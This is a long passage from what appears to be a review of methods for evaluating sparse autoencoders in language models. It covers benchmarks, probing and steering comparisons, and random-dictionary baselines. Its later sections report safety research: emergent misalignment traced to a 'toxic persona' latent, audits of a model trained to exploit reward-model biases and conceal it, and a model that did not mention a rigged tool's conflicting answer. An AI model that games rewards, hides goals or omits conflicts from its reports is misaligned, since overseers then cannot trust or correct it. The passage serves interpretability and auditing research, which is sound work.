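They also tested a random baseline of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed frozen at their random initial values. These did much worse on control than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences. This agrees with Korznikov and colleagues' RAVEL results at layer 12 of Gemma, where a completely frozen decoder also did much worse.

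The 2024 preprint also reports that the frozen SAEs matched ordinary SAEs trained on general text, the kind researchers usually publish and use. This comparison favors the frozen SAEs, because their encoders were trained on exactly these sentences, while the general SAEs' latents had to cover all kinds of text. An SAE with a frozen decoder, trained on general text, would be a fairer baseline.

Comparison with the reference also showed that the SAEs had missed some features. At one of the heads that copy names, the activations carry both the subject and the object, and removing either affects the model's output. In the best run of a wide search over training settings, 85% of object names had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5. For subject names, the best run reached only 10%. The object vectors were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, latents for subjects began to appear.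 Autointerp could not detect this gap because it scores only the latents an SAE has.

The preprint concluded that SAEs gave less control over the model than supervised features did. The 2025 version is more favourable because it added the gated and TopK designs, but their success may be largely limited to SAEs trained for the task. In a further experiment on a small model trained on children's stories, TopK SAEs trained on the same stories could not match the reference's edits, even when the evaluator changed eight latents.

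### An upper bound for factual edits

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used RAVEL to test whether an edit could change a city's country in the model without changing its continent, or the reverse. As an upper bound, they used distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns a rotation of the activation vector that puts the two facts in separate coordinates. They also tested unrotated neurons and four public SAEs. In each case, they fitted a mask to select what to copy from one city to another.

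The table gives disentanglement scores in per cent. The best SAE is a TopK model from OpenAI.

| What the edit changes | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised coordinates | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| Best SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Other three SAEs | 43–59 | 45–57 | 44–64 | 39–62 |

The supervised scores show that the model keeps the two facts in separable parts of the activation vector, so the SAEs' low scores can't be due to the model failing to separate them. The comparison somewhat favours the supervised method. The data cover only 40 cities and the test pairs can reuse cities from training, so some of the method's success could be memorisation.

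The neurons' 72% may be close to what a method would score without separating country from continent at all. To change the country at layer 1, the mask copied 89% of the neurons, and the country came out right 96% of the time but the continent only 46%. To change the continent, it copied just 12% of the neurons, and the country came out right 97% of the time but the continent only 48%. These look like the results of copying nearly everything in the first case and nearly nothing in the second. If slightly under half of the city pairs share a continent, either shortcut would score about 72%, and the best SAE would be barely better.

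The supervised score falls after layer 7 of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers, because by then the model has moved information about the city away from the city's token. A RAVEL comparison is informative only at a layer where a supervised method does well. The ties that Korznikov and colleagues found at layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, where every SAE scored about 0.5, would be easier to interpret with a supervised score as an upper bound.

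### First letters and missed cases

A short program can compute spelling labels from the text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave Gemma-2-2B lists of words with their first letters, ending with a word whose letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that last word, then found the SAE latent whose encoder row was closest to each probe. No SAE's latents were as accurate as the probes. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to miss many words but make few false detections, and the reverse was true at a high L0.

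One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Another latent fired on "short" instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

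To check that this component mattered, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, which affected the model's choice of letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent before zeroing it. SAEBench measures this pattern, which is called feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions p and c, both of length 1, so the activation for "short" is p + c. Two separate latents would each fire at 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent with direction (p + c)/√2 can reconstruct the same vector by firing at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers its penalty by not activating the general latent on this word. In a toy experiment with four features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently,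 but absorption appeared when one could occur only together with another.

The absorption rate counts such cases in several steps:

1. Find the latent, or small group of latents, that best detects the letter.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those latents fires.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active latent would hurt the spelling.
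4. Count the word if the most important latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the count by the number of words that the probe gets right.

The cosine threshold is lenient. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 0.025 is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the average for a random direction, so roughly one random latent in nine would pass it. The requirement for one dominant latent makes the test strict. Chanin and colleagues expect the rate to underestimate absorption, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent fires weakly.

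However, a low absorption rate doesn't show that a dictionary is good. A random dictionary would probably have a low rate too, because it would rarely have one latent that dominates the spelling of a word. First-letter F1 is a better test against random baselines. If a network gives every token an unrelated random vector and the test words differ from the training words, the vectors give no clue to the test words' spelling, so latents for single tokens would not be enough to predict their first letters.

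The task can also reveal missed cases such as "short", which autointerp rarely detects. Researchers still test new SAE designs this way. For example, *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same first-letter set-up to measure absorption and how often one letter's feature splits into several latents.

The absorption rate can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved information about the letter to the position where the model answers, so editing the original word has little effect. This makes it more plausible that the flat RAVEL scores at layer 19 have the same cause, though facts about cities may move at different layers.

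### Grammars and compiled programs

Researchers can also choose the language a network learns. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and a fragment of English. More than 99% of the strings the models generated were valid. The grammars provide labels such as the number of open brackets or a word's part of speech.

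TopK SAEs had latents for many of these properties. One latent fired exactly when an arithmetic sequence needed one more expression to be complete. That depends on the whole sequence so far, so the latent must reflect something the network computed. But when Menon and colleagues fixed the latent at its highest value, at zero or at the negative of its highest value, the model still produced the right number of expressions for each test sequence. A latent for adjectives also had no visible effect on the model's text.

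Both latents would get a perfect score on a probing metric and zero on an editing metric. The network may still use these properties, because if other latents carry the same information, changing only one would have little effect. A test that changed several related latents together, as RAVEL's mask does, could distinguish this redundancy from a direction that the network doesn't use.

The results also depended heavily on training details. With TopK SAEs on the English fragment, 92% of generated sentences remained grammatical when reconstructions replaced the activations, averaged over dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. When the SAE normalised both its inputs and its reconstructions, only 0.4% did. A difference between two SAEs' scores could therefore come from a setting unrelated to what either has learned. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) continues this approach by comparing SAE designs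 on a formal language, using F1 scores to measure how well their latents match parts of speech.

Small algorithmic tasks make it practical to follow training for much longer. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a transformer for arithmetic modulo 113 and compared dictionaries from different seeds. Reconstruction stopped improving by about epoch 20, when the dictionaries were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than a thousand epochs and levelled off at a mean max cosine of 0.73, against about 0.30 for random dictionaries. These results fit the lazy-training hypothesis early in a run but not at the end.

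The compiler Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training, and assigns directions in the residual stream to the program's variables. The features and the circuit that uses them are then both known. But these directions don't overlap unless someone compresses the model afterwards, so an SAE has no superposition to undo, and its success would be weak evidence that it could work on a language model.

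InterpBench is a collection of semi-synthetic transformers trained in the ordinary way, except for a constraint that ties chosen components to the variables of a known algorithm. The constraint determines which component carries a variable, but not which direction within the component represents it. An evaluator could train an SAE on that component, swap the latents that track the variable, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. These models can therefore test edits, but they lack the list of true directions that a score like MCC requires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark provides such a list, but it can't test edits because it doesn't include a network.

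### Concepts that people can label

All of these tasks except the compiled ones are open to the objection that a concept people can label need not be a unit the network uses. Makelov and colleagues raise this objection against the board-game and city tests. The post on board games also acknowledges that an SAE that faithfully captured the model might score well below 1 on coverage.

For example, a network might store each name as the sum of two vectors, with each vector shared by two names. A latent that perfectly tracked one of these vectors would fire for both names. If the two names were equally common, the latent's F1 for either would be only 0.67. Yet swapping a few latents could still replace one name with another. Makelov and colleagues think their own SAEs are closer to a scheme of this kind than to one latent per name.

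One reply is to show that the network uses a concept before scoring any SAE on it. The supervised edits on names and cities do this, and so does removing the probe's direction from the "short" latent. These tests show that the network responds to the concept's direction, but the network may still build that direction from smaller parts.

Another reply is to score an SAE on what it can do, without requiring it to divide information among its latents in a particular way. Board reconstruction allows several latents per square, and Makelov and colleagues' control test lets the evaluator pick the latents that work best for each edit. But a dictionary whose latents are poor individually can then still score well if they work as a group. Reporting a score for single latents next to the flexible one would show how much the grouping contributes.

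The objection matters less for comparisons with random baselines than for absolute scores. If an SAE on a trained network can reconstruct a chess board and an SAE on a random network can't, the trained network's activations contain something that the random one's lack, even if "knight on f3" is not one of its basic units. A tie is harder to interpret, since both SAEs may be failing on a concept that the trained network never used.

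The table lists what each task makes known and which metrics it could calibrate.

| Task | What is known | How it is known | Metrics it can test | Resemblance to a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess and Othello | Every piece on the board | Computed from the moves | Explained variance, loss recovered, sparse probing | Trained transformers, but small and limited to one game |
| Indirect objects | Both names, their order and the heads that use them | Sentence templates, confirmed by edits | Reconstruction, F1 of latents, edits with few latents | A real language model on a few templates |
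| Countries and continents | Two facts per city, stored separably | Labels and a supervised rotation | RAVEL | A real language model on 40 cities |
| First letters | The spelling of each word | Computed from the text | Sparse probing, autointerp, absorption | A real language model on one narrow skill |
| Formal languages | Bracket depth, missing expressions, parts of speech | Computed from the grammar | Sparse probing, edits to single latents | Small transformers on artificial text |
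| Compiled programs (Tracr) | Every variable and its direction | Built into the weights | Feature recovery, reconstruction, edits | Low, with no learning and little superposition |
| Semi-synthetic transformers (InterpBench) | The component that carries each variable | Imposed during training | Edits | Learned weights, but simple algorithms |

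## Whether the features are useful in practice

Researchers can also judge an SAE without a list of true features, by testing whether it helps with a task more than the alternatives do. Since 2025, SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods at detecting and steering concepts that researchers chose in advance. They have done better at finding concepts that nobody had specified. Few of these studies included a random dictionary, so when an SAE succeeds, it is rarely clear that its learned directions were responsible.

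### Probing under difficult conditions

The encoder computes latents from the activation vector, so they contain no information that the vector lacks. With plenty of clean data, a probe on the raw activations should do at least as well as one on latents. An SAE could still help when data are poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has less room to fit noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea under four conditions:

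- scarce data, with as few as two training examples
- class imbalance, with between 5% and 95% positive examples
- label noise, with up to half of the labels flipped at random
- covariate shift, where the test texts differ systematically from the training texts, for instance in language

The study used activations from Gemma-2-9B and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. It compared sparse probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

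For scarce and imbalanced data, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method scores best on validation data. They measured how the practitioner's test score changed when SAE probes were added to the options. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner picks the SAE probe, which lowers the test score by 0.02. Choosing the best probe by its test score would hide such losses.

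With up to 1,024 clean, balanced examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Because validation data would be misleading under label noise and covariate shift, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those settings. The SAE probe was no better under noise and often worse under shift.

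One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent was too narrow for the task, but it may still have matched something the network represents.

The result also depended on how much effort went into the baselines. An earlier study had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also pooled latents over every token, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline probes still used only the last token. When the baselines could also use every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

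### Steering and detection in AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, so that the text expresses a chosen concept. With an SAE, this usually means adding a multiple of one latent's decoder direction to the activations. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE steering with other ways to control a model, and tested how well each method detects concepts.

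The evaluation covered 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, which should have favoured the SAEs. Supervised methods got 144 training examples per concept. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

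| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This simple method beat the SAE on both tasks.

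Most of the SAE's deficit in detection disappeared when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent. The dictionary often had a latent that could detect the concept, but choosing by the published descriptions had selected a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that the quality of the descriptions explains part of the poor result. Word counts scored 0.914 without using the model's activations, so detection in this dataset is easy, and a random dictionary might also score well.

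It is harder to judge the features from the steering column. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that tracks a concept accurately is not necessarily good for steering. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, and SAE steering then came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. A rough calculation suggests that a supervised search would have difficulty finding usable directions in a random dictionary. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best has a cosine of only about 0.08 with any given steering direction. Moving the activation one unit in the steering direction would take an edit about twelve units long, nearly all of it in irrelevant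 directions. With a soft-frozen latent whose cosine is 0.6, the edit would be only 1.7 units long. Single-latent steering should therefore distinguish a fully frozen decoder from a trained one, but it may not do so for a soft-frozen decoder.

Peng, Movva and colleagues report in *Position* (2025) that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would deprioritise SAE research, partly because of the negative results.

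### Losing to a probe and tying with a random dictionary

A team that only needs to detect hateful messages has good reason to prefer a supervised probe that works better than an SAE. But the SAE's lower performance is weak evidence about whether its features are real, because it would probably do worse than the probe whether they were real or arbitrary. On SynthSAEBench, supervised probes had a higher F1 than SAEs even though every feature was real and simple to detect. A supervised method trains on labels for the exact concept being tested, while an SAE has to divide its latents among everything in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

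A random dictionary has no labels and has learned nothing. If it does as well as a trained SAE on a task where the SAE clearly helps, the SAE's training is not the reason it helps. Comparing an SAE with a random baseline can give the opposite answer from comparing it with the usual method for a task. In the chess experiments, SAE latents covered the board far better than latents from a random network, but far less well than supervised probes. An SAE and a random dictionary can also beat the usual method by the same amount, in which case the SAE would be useful, but not because of the features it learned.

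### Concepts that nobody specified

Detection and steering both start from a known concept. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to problems where the goal is to find the concept. For example, an analyst may want to know which properties of a headline attract readers, but has nothing to label or put in a prompt until someone proposes a property. An SAE supplies thousands of candidates, and the analyst can keep the ones that predict readership.

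One of their main examples is a 2025 study by Movva and others. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, selected the latents that predicted the outcome and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more engagement. The method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or selecting entries of the embeddings directly. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

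Once analysts have put a hypothesis into words, they can label the headlines directly and no longer need the latent. A latent that misses half of its cases can therefore still lead to a true hypothesis, even though it would be a poor detector. This is a good reason to expect SAEs to do better at discovery than at detection.

A successful discovery may also reveal nothing about the network. Surprise could attract readers whether or not a language model represents surprise as a direction. This hardly matters for social science or for describing how models' answers differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAEs to generate hypotheses about such differences, including that Grok-4 often asks users for more context. But a claim about a model's internal computation also needs to be tested by intervening on the model. In Peng and colleagues' other main example, researchers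 found that a "rabbit" feature was active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the line of a poem that would end in "rabbit". They then intervened on the model to confirm that it was planning the rhyme.

Peng and colleagues sorted the results into known and unknown concepts after the fact, so new cases would be a better test of this distinction. The alternatives to sparse autoencoders are also stronger for detecting known concepts, where supervised methods work well, than for open-ended discovery, where methods are less developed.

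Kantamneni and colleagues found two cases where a discovery did not require an SAE. One latent fired mostly on full stops and distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUROC of 0.82, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop. But an ordinary logistic regression probe, run on other text, also responded most to punctuation. Another latent helped reveal wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but logistic regression also flagged mislabeled sentences.

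The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled CoLA sentences. Since the two were about equally accurate overall, the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones. Kantamneni and colleagues do grant that, in principle, SAEs have the advantage of being able to separate several properties that distinguish the same two groups, whereas a probe gives a single coarse direction.

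To test the discovery argument fairly, researchers would choose the question in advance, put equal effort into every method, and count the distinct hypotheses that hold up on new data.

### The toxic persona latent

The best-known safety result from SAEs concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and others had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to look for the cause:

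1. They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most.
2. They added each latent's decoder direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.
3. They subtracted the same directions from the activations of misaligned models.
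4. They read the texts on which the ten latents fired.

The latent with the strongest effect fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original model malicious, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The reduction is the more independent evidence, because the researchers had selected the latents for their ability to make the original model malicious.

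Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened them. Some evidence for this doesn't depend on the SAE. When the team rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

The latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

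Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case for discovery because they already knew the behaviour and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three related to sarcasm were still in the top 100. They did not test whether anyone could establish the latents' effects without knowing which behaviour to measure. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) improves the comparison by using a reference model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so that changes due to the domain cancel out.

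The main text of the 2025 study does not include a random-dictionary baseline. Wang and colleagues report making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, but they give no measured comparison. An obvious alternative is to use the average difference between the misaligned and original models' activations, a single direction that might steer the model and give early warning just as well. But it would not separate the toxic persona from sarcasm, and steering with these two latents had different effects. The toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent could produce factual errors.

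### Audits of models with planted goals

An audit is closer to true discovery because the auditor does not know what is wrong with the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models, one that turns an activation vector into a written description and another that tries to rebuild the vector from that description.

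The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted goal. Its training documents described a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it found that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

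Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably raise the success rate in any combination of tools. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. However, the comparison was uneven because the NLA began as a copy of the target and inherited its knowledge of the documents, while the SAE learned only from activations on generic text. NLA descriptions also contain made-up details, so they need checking.

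Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own training data but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fictional study, so what the SAE had learned mattered. But the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a search tool for incriminating text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect, without isolating anything the target computed.

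Auditors of commercial models have used SAE features as supporting evidence. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers gave it a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features influence an output. A feature for "ends in 91" that was active before the tool call influenced the answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

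### Practical studies with a random dictionary

Two studies from autumn 2026 did include a random dictionary. In both, the trained dictionary's clear advantage was that people or language models could name its latents.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a clinical trial would be completed, based on its plan. One language model named each latent and another tested the name, as in autointerp. A simple probe then learned which named concepts were associated with completion in past trials. The random dictionary used for comparison had the same number of latents as the SAE and the same number active per token.

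| Test | Trained SAE | Random dictionary | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert-labelled attributes detected with F1 above 0.5 (of 167) | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Names that passed the standard test | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names that passed a test with weak activations | 25% | 4% | 7% |

Shen says only that the SAE probe was "at least as accurate" as the random dictionary's probe at predicting completion. A researcher who measured only accuracy could have credited the SAE's features for a result that random directions nearly matched.

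Shen also gave a DeepSeek language model the concepts as written evidence, along with their measured associations with past outcomes. The model's balanced accuracy rose from 61.0% to 71.2%. With only the concept names, it was 59.4%, so the gain depended on statistics from past trials. In the main text, the evidence comes only from the trained SAE. It is unclear how much of the gain needed an SAE, because the random dictionary also had some nameable latents and a language model could propose concepts without any dictionary.

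In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE latents can reveal that a model has been fine-tuned. In Qwen3-1.7B, they recorded which latents at one layer fired together with which latents at a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. Their figures imply that brief fine-tuning replaced about 300 of these pairs. Two fine-tuning runs with different seeds differed in about 180 pairs, so the change from fine-tuning was larger than run-to-run noise.

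A random encoder of the same width and sparsity also detected the change, although Chen and colleagues tried only one random draw and compared it with the noise from a different training method. They conclude that a trained dictionary is needed to name the features but not to detect the change. An early-warning system like the one Wang and colleagues propose might therefore work with random directions if it only had to raise an alarm, but it would need better directions to identify what had gone wrong.

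| Study | Task | Result for the trained SAE | Random dictionary in the main text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probing | No average gain over other probes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Detection and steering | Well behind simpler methods | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Explaining emergent misalignment | Found latents that control it | No |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Finding a planted goal | No reliable gain | No |
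| Shen | Predicting trial outcomes | Accurate, with concepts that a model could name | Yes; far fewer nameable latents |
| Chen and colleagues | Detecting fine-tuning | Detected the change | Yes; also detected it |

### An audit with frozen dictionaries

None of these studies compared trained dictionaries with Korznikov and colleagues' frozen ones on the same discovery or audit task. Such a comparison should use a task on which a trained SAE already helps. The SAE added nothing in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, so a frozen dictionary could at best have matched it. The earlier audit, which used an SAE trained on the target's documents, and the search for persona latents would be better choices.

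Every auditing agent would have the same tools except for the dictionary. One group would get a trained SAE, three would each get a different frozen version, one would get a fully random dictionary, and one would get no dictionary. The SAEs would share training data, width and L0. One language model would describe the latents of every dictionary, and neither it nor the agents would be told which dictionary they were using.

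As with the standard metrics, the right baseline depends on which part of the dictionary the agents use. If they only read descriptions and check where latents activate, the fair baseline is the frozen encoder or the fully random dictionary. If they also steer the model, the frozen decoder also becomes an informative baseline.

If agents with the trained SAE found the planted goal far more often than agents with a random dictionary, the SAE's training would have contributed something useful, though possibly only information about the text. If all the dictionaries helped equally, the benefit would come from having a searchable index of activations, regardless of which directions it used. If the trained SAE tied only with the soft-frozen version, the result would be as hard to interpret as the tie on RAVEL.

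*AuditBench* (2026) provides a setting for comparing trained SAEs with random dictionaries. It contains models with hidden behaviours, includes SAEs among the agent's tools and runs the agent 16 times for each model and set of tools. Sixteen runs with each dictionary on one model would be too few. If agents succeeded 60% of the time with a trained SAE and 30% with a random dictionary, the expected gap would be only about 1.8 standard errors. Ten models, with 16 runs per dictionary on each, would make a gap of about ten percentage points detectable for those models. Each type of dictionary would also need several training seeds, so that the result did not depend on one lucky dictionary.

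A cheaper version could use headlines. Researchers would use each dictionary to generate hypotheses about what attracts readers, then test them on new headlines with fresh labels. Random latents take almost no compute to generate, so a random dictionary could make up for a low success rate with more candidates. At the rates in Shen's harder naming test, it would need about six times as many latents to yield the same number of usable names, and many of those names might repeat the same few obvious concepts. The researchers should therefore allow every dictionary the same number of descriptions and tests, and count only distinct hypotheses that the new data confirm.
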